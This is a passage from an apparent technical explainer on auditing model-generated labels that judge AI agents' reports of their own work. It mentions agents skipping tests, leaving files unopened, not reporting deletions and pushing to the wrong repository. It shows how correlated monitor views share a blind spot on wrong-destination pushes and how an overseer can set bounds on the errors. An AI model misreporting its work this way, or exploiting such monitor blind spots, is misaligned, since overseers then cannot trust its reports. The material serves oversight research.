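All 25 wrong labels are for reports of work that went to the wrong place. A simple random sample of 300 agreed reports would also have revealed this problem, since about 49 would have come from the delivery category. But it would have included only about six reports of deleted data or changed permissions, too few to support a useful limit there.

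There are ten planted faults of each of four kinds. The experts catch all 30 skipped tests, unopened files and unreported deletions, but only eight of the ten pushes to the wrong repository. After correcting for these misses, the error rate among delivery reports is probably nearer 31% (25%/0.8), or 1,000 of the 3,200. This correction is rough, because eight out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate from about 49% to 94%. The views accept nine of the ten wrong-repository faults, which confirms the blind spot without relying on the experts.

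The overseer now has four options.

Continuing the training would make sense if the two views disagreed on most of the remaining errors. Here, resolving all 400 disagreements correctly would still leave the 1,000 errors that both views make. The 25 corrected labels could go into the training data, but about 975 wrong ones would contradict them.

Adding a less dependent view is more promising. Another language model might help only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues paired simple probes from different model families instead of the same one, the error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. A short program that compares each push's destination with the branch the pull request tracks would be a better choice, because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets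 delivery.

Until the program exists, the overseer should withhold all 3,200 labels in the delivery category. An automatic rule based on vote strength wouldn't do this. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes treating an answer as correct only when it has enough votes and a clear lead over the runner-up, but these labels would meet both conditions because the views are confident and unanimous about the reports. The other two categories pass the audit, which leaves 16,400 usable labels. Adding the two categories' separate upper limits gives at most about 360 wrong labels, or 2.2%, with a joint confidence of at least 90%.

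A classifier trained on those labels needs a separate test before it judges delivery reports. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) proves a guarantee for a model trained on filtered pseudo-labels, but only on examples that pass the filter.

If the errors had been spread through the 16,000 ordinary reports, the overseer should have abandoned all the pseudo-labels, because setting aside one category would not have removed the errors. The overseer should also abandon them if they don't improve the classifier. To check this, it should train a second classifier on real labels alone and test both classifiers on real labels held out from training. It now has 580 real labels, including the original 200 but not the planted cases.

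In this case, the overseer abstains on delivery reports and builds the program. It then uses the 80 reserved labels to check a fresh sample of delivery reports on which the program and both views agree. If the sample contained no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3.7% and the category would pass, but a single error would raise the limit to almost 6% and the category would fail. Even if the program had reduced the true error rate to 1%, a sample of 80 would contain at least one error 55% of the time, so the overseer may need a larger reserve or have to leave the delivery reports to people.
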